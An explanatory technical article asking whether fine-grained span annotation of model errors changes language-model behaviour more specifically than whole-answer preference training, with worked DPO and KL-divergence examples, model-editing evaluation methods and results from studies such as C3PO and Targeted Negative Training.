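# Does fine-grained annotation of model failures change behaviour more specifically than standard preference training?

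## What is being claimed, and how do the two kinds of training work?

After a language model's first training on large amounts of text, developers correct it using judgements of what it writes. In standard preference training, a person usually compares two whole answers to the same question and picks the better one. In fine-grained annotation, the person marks where an answer goes wrong, which may be a word, a passage or a step of reasoning, and often labels the kind of fault. Researchers have trained translation and question-answering systems on such marks, and some expect this training to change the faulty behaviour and leave the rest of the model much as it was.

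Suppose a user asks whether regular exercise lowers blood pressure. Answer A is 100 words long and is clear and correct, except that halfway through it cites a 2016 trial that never took place. Answer B is duller and cites nothing. In standard preference work, the annotator compares the two and records "B is better". This is a sequence-level label, meaning one judgement for a whole output. In fine-grained work, the annotator highlights the citation in A and notes "fabricated source". The highlighted text is called a span. Both annotators noticed the same fault, but only the fine-grained annotation records where it is.

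### From example answers to a reward

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People supply good answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each next token in them. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and answer A has about 130. People often find it harder to write an expert answer than to judge which of two answers is better, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

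Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those comparisons. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. The usual link between that number and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

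Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward. If the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.5, it predicts that an annotator will prefer B with probability $\sigma(0.7)$, about 67%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it.

In the second stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards higher scores. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus a penalty:

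$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Standard training therefore already discourages unwanted change, but it also discourages useful change, because the penalty depends on how much the model's probabilities have moved and not on whether the movement repaired a fault or damaged something good.

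The reward is also coarse. In the usual set-up, the last token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*). Answer A therefore gets one score for all 130 tokens.

### The DPO loss, with numbers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues started from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward, the best possible model has a closed form,

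$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it drops out. That leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly on recorded preferences:

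$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer (here B) and $y_l$ the rejected one (here A).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded preferences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
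- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for answer $y$, and it is zero when training begins.
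- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the model to that copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before. Logarithms are natural.

Take invented but plausible values, with the model partway through training:

| Answer | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability, model in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (preferred) | −150 | −148 | +2 |
| A (rejected) | −140 | −145 | −5 |

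This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, which Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe as common in *GAW-PO*. Before training, the two models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. With the differences now at 2 and −5, the bracket equals $0.1 \times (2 - (-5)) = 0.7$. Since $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, the loss has fallen to 0.403, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers B has risen from 50% to 67%.

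*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the derivation of DPO's equivalence with two-stage RLHF assumes a model that can represent every possible assignment of probabilities to answers, as if each answer to each question had its own adjustable entry in a table. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are question–answer pairs, so it generally cannot change one answer's probability while holding all the others fixed. This limit applies to every method here, however fine the annotation.

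### One judgement, 130 tokens

The −5 in the table is a total. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $T$ is the length. The DPO loss depends on the total alone. Say the false citation takes up eight tokens of answer A, positions 61 to 68. One model could reach −5 by taking all of it from those eight and leaving the other 122 as they were; the citation would then be less than 1% as likely as before in that spot. Another could take 0.038 from each of the 130 tokens, and the citation would still be about three quarters as likely as it was. A third could leave the citation untouched and take the whole five from the sound explanation around it. The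 loss is 0.403 in every case.

The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, also treats each answer as a whole. For one pair, the update raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, both with the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times an answer's difference in the table. This coefficient starts at 0.05 and has dropped to 0.033 in the worked example, because the model already ranks the pair correctly. The same coefficient applies to all 130 tokens of A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that DPO masks no intermediate tokens and that the gradient flows through every position of both answers.

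Tokens that share a coefficient can still move by different amounts. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability, taken with respect to the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, has size $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The size is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 99% and 1.6 for one with a probability of 20%. Training therefore pushes down mainly on the tokens of A that the model considered unlikely. These may include an invented author's surname, but also an apt and unusual word in the explanation.

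Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem: the result comes at the end, and the learner has to work out which earlier choices led to it. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) observe in *Se-DPO* that one wrong fact can flip a preference, while filler words rarely matter to a reader. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) likewise note in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* that bad text is usually bad because of some part of it. The case for annotating spans is that, if the annotator has already located the eight tokens, training can target them with less need to change the other 122.

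DPO can in principle assign credit to the right tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rewrote DPO token by token and proved that it can represent any reward that assigns separate values to tokens, up to differences that affect neither the best model nor the preferences. Whether it assigns credit correctly depends on the data. Ordinary words appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so over thousands of pairs the increases and decreases in their probability should roughly cancel, while fabricated citations appear mostly in rejected answers. The researchers also planted a false salary and a false job title in a short summary, and the token rewards of a DPO-trained model singled out the false words, though they call this evidence qualitative. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows another answer pair in which DPO's rewards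 were nearly uniform across tokens, with lower values on only some of the wrong ones. These two hand-picked examples don't show how often either result occurs.

The reply narrows the claim. Marked spans identify the fault directly, while comparisons identify it only on average across many pairs, and that average misleads when the fault tends to occur alongside some other feature. If answers with invented sources also tend to be more detailed, training on plain preferences can push the model towards writing less detail, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't separate the effect of invented sources from that of detail.

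### How a marked span enters training

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders methods for training on verbal feedback by how much they compress it, from using the full text of a critique to reducing it to a single preference. Marked spans are mostly used in training in one of three ways.

The most direct method is a loss on the marked tokens. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) uses translations in which professional translators have marked errors and graded their severity. For a span with probability $p_{\mathrm{span}}$, the loss is $-|w| \log(1 - p_{\mathrm{span}})$, which is large when the model is likely to write the span and zero when it never would. The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The loss applies to the whole span because some tokens inside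 an error are correct. For example, if a model wrongly writes "disguise" as "dis" plus "guise", the mistake is in "dis", and "guise" is a good continuation. Text before the first error gets ordinary supervised training, and correct text after it gets none, since it follows words that the corrected model should not have written. On answer A, this would raise the probability of tokens 1 to 60, lower that of tokens 61 to 68 and ignore the rest. Raising the probability of the first 60 also changes the model in a way the annotator did not request.

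Lowering a token's probability also doesn't determine which other tokens become more likely. Targeted Negative Training, by Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, specifies this by giving the model a full target distribution at each position. Suppose that at position 61 the original model gave 0.5 to the token that opens the false citation, 0.3 to a full stop and 0.2 to "and". The target sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. At unmarked positions, the target is the original model's distribution. The loss therefore penalises other changes to the model's behaviour, at least on the kinds of text that the training set covers.

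Another method turns the marks into rewards. Wu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each kind of fault. One scores the relevance of each part of a sentence, one scores the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one scores the completeness of the whole answer. Reinforcement learning then applies each score at the end of the segment it covers, so the sentence with the false citation gets a low factual score without lowering the scores of the sentences around it. The precision of the training depends on how precisely the reward models locate faults in answers that no annotator has seen. In mathematical reasoning, the segment is often a step. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a related method, Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a right and a wrong continuation of the correct steps before it.

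The third route keeps DPO and changes the pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) ask annotators to highlight what they like and dislike and to tick reasons. The model that wrote the answer then rewrites the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each version is paired with the one before it. For answer A, the pair would be the original and a copy without the citation. Both share the same prompt and first 60 tokens, so the terms for those tokens cancel exactly in the DPO loss. The words after the citation are also the same, but their context differs, so their terms cancel only approximately. Most of what remains comes from the citation and whatever replaced it. However, DPO can fail badly on pairs this similar.

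Training can also be fine-grained without fine-grained human annotation. Dutulescu and colleagues multiply each rejected token's term in the DPO sum by a weight between 0 and 1, which they compute from gradients before training. Zhao and colleagues recompute such weights during training. If either method beats DPO, that would support treating tokens differently, but it would not show whether human annotations are worth collecting.

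### Better, cheaper or more specific

People who favour fine-grained annotation have made three separate claims for it. The first is that it gives better answers overall. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues have this aim in their translation work, and they state that they are not concerned with precise updates. The second is that it gives more improvement per hour of human work. Assessing this claim starts with annotation time. Wu and colleagues report about six minutes per question for either kind of label, and CH-Wang and colleagues report that their full protocol took 9% longer than a plain choice between two answers. The third is that the change is more specific, meaning that the model's other behaviour changes less for the same reduction in the fault. This is the stated goal of Targeted Negative Training. CH-Wang and colleagues use the phrase "localized, targeted edits" to describe their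 training pairs, which leaves open whether the trained model's behaviour changed in an equally local way.

Training can be highly specific yet barely raise a model's overall quality score, and the reverse can also happen. If a model invents a source in one answer out of twenty, and training removes every invented source and changes nothing else, a judge comparing the old and new models will see identical answers 19 times out of 20. If ties split evenly, the new model wins only 52.5% of comparisons, even though the training fully corrected the problem. A second model might stop inventing sources but also become longer and warmer, and win 65%. It would score much higher on overall quality even though its training was clearly less specific.

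Improvement per hour of annotation doesn't measure specificity either. In CH-Wang and colleagues' protocol, one annotated comparison can yield about ten training pairs, where a plain choice yields one. More pairs may well mean better answers for the same wages, though they warn against simply counting pairs. But a method that improves answers more per hour can still have any amount of side effects. A method could also be slow and expensive yet still be the most specific one available, which might be what a developer wants for a model that already works well.

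A loss applied only to the eight marked tokens can still change other behaviour, because the weights that produce those tokens also produce other text. A useful correction has to do more than stop the model inventing this one trial in answers about blood pressure. It has to extend to other invented sources, on other subjects, without discouraging citations of genuine ones. A loss on marked tokens uses the annotator's highlight but not the accompanying note, "fabricated", so a model could fit it equally well by citing nothing.

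## When is a change in behaviour specific, and how can that be measured?

Suppose a model invents a source in 20% of its answers to medical questions before training and in 5% afterwards. The target effect is the change in the behaviour that the annotation was about, here a drop of 15 percentage points, or three quarters of the original rate. The off-target effect is the change that the same training causes in any other behaviour. For example, the model might now cite fewer genuine papers, write shorter answers or refuse more questions about history. Specificity means a small off-target effect for a given target effect.

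Side effects make a change less specific even when they are welcome. If training a model not to invent sources also makes its answers clearer, users benefit, but the training has still changed something that nobody marked. Specificity describes only how far a change spreads, so whether the result is good has to be judged separately. Changes in opposite directions also shouldn't cancel out, so *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) averages the absolute size of the changes on prompts where a correction does not apply.

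### Which prompts should change?

Stephan and colleagues study corrections that apply only in some contexts, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. They sort test prompts into three groups. In-scope prompts are those where the correction should apply. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope prompts in wording or topic, but the correction should not change the model's behaviour on them. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated. The middle column below gives their example, and the right-hand column applies the same scheme to invented sources.

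| Prompt | Correction: for specific Python coding questions, reply with code only | Correction: do not invent sources |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | "Which trials show that exercise lowers blood pressure?" |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | "Write a spoof medical paper with made-up references." |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | "How many kilometres is 30 miles?" |

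The near-scope prompts are the hardest test. A model that has learned to answer with bare code whenever the word "Python" appears would pass on the queue and Haiti prompts and fail only on the question about Julia. Off-target effects can also occur on in-scope prompts. Training may remove both the invented trial and the plain explanation from the answer about blood pressure, so an evaluator has to measure other behaviours there as well.

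### The smallest change that removes a fault

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Targeted Negative Training, give specificity a formal ideal, which they call a minimal targeted update. Among all the probability distributions that never produce an unwanted output, it is the one closest to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

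Here $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one. For each output $y$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The order of $q$ and $p$ matters. With the new distribution first, as above, the measure is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps them, which means dividing by the new probability, and that is zero for every output the update has removed. Forward KL is therefore infinite for every candidate and can't be used to rank them.

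The solution is the same delete-and-rescale rule that Targeted Negative Training applies at each marked token. If $U$ is the set of unwanted outputs and $p(U)$ its original probability, the rule divides every other probability by $1 - p(U)$. Call the resulting distribution $q^*$. To see why it is the closest, take any $q$ that avoids $U$ and substitute $p(y) = (1-p(U))\,q^*(y)$ into the formula:

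$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \ln\frac{1}{1-p(U)}$$

The last term is the same for every candidate and measures the change that removing the fault requires. The term before it is never negative and reaches zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$. Rescaling makes the smallest change because it preserves the ratios between the acceptable outputs, so an output that was two and a half times as likely as another before the update still is afterwards.

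Take one position in an answer, where the original model gives 0.5 to a full stop, 0.3 to a bracket that opens an invented citation, and 0.2 to a comma. Three ways of removing the citation compare as follows:

| | Full stop | Invented citation | Comma | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delete and rescale | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
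| Give all the freed probability to the full stop | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.376 |
| Give all the freed probability to the comma | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.458 |

The minimum is $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.357$ nats. Moving everything to the comma adds 0.101 nats. That excess is the off-target part of the change, because nobody asked for commas to become as common as full stops.

Rejection sampling is a more intuitive way to reach the same distribution. It draws answers from the original model, discarding any that contain the fault, until one passes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this gives exactly the closest distribution that always passes. It also proves, under simplifying conditions that real networks don't meet, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest passing model that the network can represent.

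This complicates the case for marked spans, because a pass-or-fail reward labels a whole answer. In principle, a developer could reach the ideal without anyone marking a passage. But the label would have to depend on the fault alone, and an ordinary preference does not. Marked spans may also require far less data, though experiments would need to test this.

The ideal gives different results when applied to whole answers and to single tokens. Suppose half of a model's answers open with "Studies" and half with "Exercise", and half of those that open with "Studies" go on to invent a source. Deleting the bad answers and rescaling the rest leaves only a third opening with "Studies", and the result is 0.288 nats from the original. Targeted Negative Training deletes and rescales token by token, which keeps the openings at half and half and changes only the later choice. Measured over whole answers,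 that result is 0.347 nats from the original. The token-level version is further away by the formula, but it is arguably more specific because it leaves the openings alone.

Rescaling also raises the probability of every output that the annotator didn't flag, including bad ones. If the comma in the table usually leads into a different invented source, deleting the bracket makes that source more likely, because the comma's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.286. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and conclude that the method depends on high-quality annotation.

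### Older tests from model editing

Nobody can inspect every output of a real model, so evaluators test a sample of prompts. Much of the method comes from model editing, which alters a trained model's weights to change one fact that it states. Researchers there usually measure three things, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) has a compact example:

- Efficacy is whether the edit worked. After an edit to the answer to "Which fictional universe does Super-man belong to?", the model should give the new answer to that question.
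- Generalization is whether the edit carries over to paraphrases, such as "In which fictional universe does Super-man exist?"
- Specificity, in the editing sense, is whether unrelated facts survive. The model should answer a question about baseball's home-run record as it did before.

The baseball question is a weak test, because an edit to Superman is unlikely to affect the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness when they edited GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts barely changed, from 24.2% before editing to 23.2% after plain fine-tuning. They then built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, each with test prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a neighbour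 is Montesquieu, whose mother tongue was also French and should stay French. On these prompts, the model preferred the true answer 78.1% of the time before editing and 40.4% of the time after plain fine-tuning.

Their results for the larger GPT-J show why all three measurements are necessary. Plain fine-tuning produced the new fact on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.6% of paraphrases, but the model got only 10.3% of neighbouring facts right, down from 83.0%. When they capped how much each weight could change, accuracy on neighbouring facts recovered to 78.6%, but success on paraphrases fell to 47.9%. An evaluator who looked only at the edited sentence and its neighbours would have concluded that the cap made the edit far more specific without any drawback, and would have missed that success on paraphrases had fallen by about half.

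Even the neighbour test misses a good deal. In one case described by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, and any mention of the Louvre then led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome too. They made CounterFact harder by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt, so that the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it completes a sentence about Montesquieu's. These are the shares of neighbour prompts on which GPT-J still preferred the true answer:

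| Editing method | Standard neighbour prompts | With the edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 79% | 54% |
| ROME (rewrites one layer) | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT (rewrites several layers) | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, so the distracting sentence causes part of the drop. But ROME and MEMIT lose 46 and 42 points, against 25 for capped fine-tuning. Capped fine-tuning, which looked no better than the others on the standard prompts, is therefore the most specific method on this test. However, in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, it also carried over to only half as many paraphrases as ROME, so it may do less damage partly because it changes less overall.

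Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also point out that the usual score compares only two words, the old answer and the new one. After the Louvre edit, "Vatican" also became more likely, which comparing "Paris" with "Rome" doesn't show. They therefore compute the KL divergence between the old and new models over every possible next word.

Editing research still uses the CounterFact protocol, which *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls standard. It is a weak test for corrections to answers of several paragraphs, because the usual measures look only at the next few tokens after a short prompt, as *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) observes. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) goes a little further by letting the model write up to 50 tokens and counting an edit as successful only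 if the new answer appears and the old one does not. This catches models that state the new fact and then return to the old one.

### Comparing methods at equal target effect

Weaker training does less damage, so an evaluator can't compare methods only by how intact they leave the rest of the model. In the earlier example, where the invented citation had a probability of 0.3, the minimal update that removes it completely has a divergence of 0.357 nats. A clumsy update that cuts the citation only to 0.1 and gives all the freed probability to the comma, resulting in probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, has a divergence of 0.167 nats. Judged by total change, the clumsy update looks better than the ideal one because it leaves a third of the citation's original probability in place. The best possible update that cuts the citation to 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.116 nats.

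The same trap exists for whole methods. The figures below are invented. They show the share of near-scope and out-of-scope answers that change when a developer trains harder and harder with each of two methods:

| Share of the fault removed | Method X: other answers changed | Method Y: other answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% | 5% |
| 80% | 16% | 10% |
| 95% | 24% | 30% |

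Suppose a paper reports one run each of methods X and Y. X, at a gentle setting, removes 40% of the fault and changes 4% of other answers. Y, at a stronger setting, removes 80% of the fault and changes 10% of other answers. X appears more specific, but Y does less damage when both methods remove the same share of the fault, whether 40% or 80%. Dividing side effects by target effect still ranks X ahead, with 0.1 points of damage per point of repair against 0.125 for Y. The ratio would be fair only if damage grew in proportion to repair, and here it grows faster as the last of the fault is removed.

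The two methods can be compared by plotting off-target change against the share of the fault removed. Both curves start at zero, before any training, and rise. Y's curve is lower than X's until they cross somewhere between 80% and 95%. The method with the lower curve at a given share is more specific at that share, so neither method is more specific overall. A developer who is content to remove 80% of invented sources should choose Y, and one who needs to remove 95% should choose X.

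Drawing such curves takes many training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. For each method, they kept a model only if every setting that scored higher on the new task also lost more on old ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares training objectives by a similar trade-off between gain on the target task and loss on others. Zhang and colleagues plot similarity to the original model against the share of the fault that remains.

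Adjusting the models after training until they match on one axis takes less compute. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this for unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. They blend the weights from before and after training, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$, and choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the model's original score on everything else. They can then compare target effects at equal side effects, which uses the same graph but holds the other axis fixed.

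In one of their tests on Llama-2-7B, the score for the material to be forgotten started at 0.77, where lower means better forgotten. Gradient ascent, which trains against that material, pushed this score close to zero, but it did the same to the score for everything else. After the researchers blended enough of the old weights back in, gradient ascent's score on the material to be forgotten was 0.70, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from damaging the model as a whole. Negative preference optimization, a relative of DPO, reached 0.11. The two models were not perfectly matched, scoring 0.78 and 0.72 on retained material, but that gap is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The ranking did not always hold. With less material to forget, gradient ascent did better on the same model, scoring 0.13 while negative preference optimization scored 0.25. *GRU* (2025) uses the same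 blending to keep 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance, which gives three points on the curve instead of one.

Blending weights creates a model that the training method never produced, so in a comparison of annotation with standard preference training, a method could look good because its weights happen to mix well. Saving models at several stages of training avoids this problem, provided some of them have similar effects on the target behaviour.

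### Side effects that nobody tested for

All of these measurements detect side effects only in the behaviours they test. Stephan and colleagues score responses to unrelated prompts on the behaviour named in the feedback, which is reasonable because that behaviour is the most likely to change. A model trained to give bare code for Python questions would therefore score worse if it also gave bare code elsewhere, but if it became curt about the Haitian revolution, the score might not change. Measurements of the intended change can also mislead if the tests are too narrow. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested unlearning methods on a wider set of questions and found that every method left more of the unwanted knowledge, and lost more of the wanted knowledge, than narrower tests had shown. The models had learned to avoid answering certain forms of question but still held the knowledge.

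A partial remedy is to measure how much the model has changed overall. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, so they are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), holding a model close to its old behaviour on new prompts prevents forgetting only if those prompts are similar enough to the old ones. KL divergence also measures only the size of a change, so it can't distinguish a model that has stopped citing genuine papers from one that has switched to British spelling.

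Some changes beyond the corrected behaviour are desirable. Researchers who study model editing use "portability" to mean the spread of an edit to facts that follow from it. For example, if a model learns that a company has a new chief executive, it should also change its answer about who succeeded the old one. It is less clear whether correcting invented sources should also reduce invented quotations or statistics, and an annotator's note that reads "fabricated source" doesn't settle it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports the same difficulty in finding the exact boundary between a topic to be forgotten and related topics.

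The same result can count for or against a method. If training a model not to invent trials also halves the number of statistics it makes up, one evaluator may record good generalization and another a side effect. The evaluator has to decide which prompts are in scope before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose a scope that fits whatever the favoured method changed.

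## What did experiments find when they measured unwanted changes?

Two studies from 2024 measured both how well a correction worked and how much else it changed. Stephan and colleagues introduced C3PO, a method for training a model on one sentence of written feedback, and tested whether the model also followed the feedback where it didn't apply. Zhang and colleagues used Targeted Negative Training to train models on marked tokens, and measured how much of the models' other text changed. Neither team compared training on marked errors with standard preference training, so neither study settles whether annotation makes a change more specific. But both studies include comparisons that help isolate what kept a correction from changing other behaviour, and in both it was mostly information about what should stay the same.

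### One sentence of feedback

Stephan and colleagues used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in certain situations. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. One piece asks for the term "lol" in replies to texts from friends, and another asks for alliteration in suggestions for brand names. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters, separately on each piece of feedback.

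For each piece of feedback, GPT-4 listed categories of prompts where the feedback might matter and wrote in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The out-of-scope prompts came from a public collection of instructions. Mistral answered all the prompts, and no human labelled the answers. For in-scope prompts, Mistral then rewrote its answer to follow the feedback, giving a revision pair in which the rewritten answer was preferred. Its original answers to the other prompts served as examples of behaviour to keep, with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples for each piece of feedback.

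C3PO trains on all three sets at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{near}})$$

The first term is the DPO loss on the revision pairs. The other two are supervised fine-tuning losses on the model's old answers, so they penalise drift from those answers. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2 and found that both weights had to be above zero. Raising $\lambda_2$ beyond 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less and only marginally reduced unwanted change.

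The researchers scored each trained model by comparing its answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts. A score of 1 means the new answer follows the feedback and the original does not, 0 means no difference, and −1 means the reverse. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length or particular words, they used a simple rule to assign the score. For the other 86, GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to the same range. Adherence is the average score on in-scope test prompts. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope test prompts.

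| Method | Adherence where the feedback applies | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt, no training | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Distillation (supervised training on the rewritten answers) | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Distillation with negative examples | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the revision pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 |
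| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The "negative examples" are the near-scope and out-of-scope prompts with the model's old answers.

DPO and C3PO trained on the same revision pairs and differ only in C3PO's two extra loss terms, so comparing them isolates the effect of those terms. The DPO model followed the feedback less where it applied and changed more than three times as much where it didn't. The pairs were about as specific as preference pairs get, since each contrasts an answer with a version rewritten to satisfy a single rule, but training on them alone did not produce a specific change. C3PO's improvement came from examples of where the feedback does *not* apply. Such examples also halved the unwanted change from distillation, though adherence fell there too.

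C3PO beats DPO on both measures, so they can be ranked without first matching them on target effect. Its advantage over distillation with negative examples is less clear, because it has much higher adherence but slightly more unwanted change. Stephan and colleagues also compared the two measures across pieces of feedback. With the other methods, the better a model followed a piece of feedback, the more it misapplied it, whereas with C3PO misapplication rose much less steeply.

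It is odd that DPO did worse even on in-scope prompts, where it had the same pairs and no competing loss. A derivation in the same paper suggests one reason. Every preferred answer comes from one source, the rewriting model $\pi^+$, and every rejected answer from another, the original model $\pi^-$. If training could run to its optimum with the original model as reference, DPO would produce

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^-(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

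With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, the exponent is 10. Suppose the original model opens 50% of its answers with a greeting and rewriting happens to raise this to 60%. The ratio is 1.2 for answers with a greeting and 0.8 for those without. After raising both to the tenth power and rescaling, the ideal DPO model greets the user in 98% of its answers. Every systematic difference between the rewritten and original answers grows in the same way, whether or not the feedback mentioned it. A single pass over the data won't reach this optimum, so the derivation is only a plausible explanation for DPO's poor result.

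This result is only indirect evidence about annotation, because the feedback was a general rule and nobody marked specific passages. The DPO condition also differed from standard preference training, since people did not choose between two independent answers. The result applies most directly to the revision pairs that CH-Wang and colleagues build from highlighted spans. Those pairs are smaller edits than Mistral's rewrites, which may help, but they also lack examples of where a correction should not apply.

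The measurements also favour C3PO to some degree. GPT-4 wrote the near-scope prompts for both training and testing from the same 32 categories, so the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. GPT-4 also graded most of the answers, so any biases it has as a judge could affect the results. The measure of unwanted change covers only the behaviour that the feedback names.

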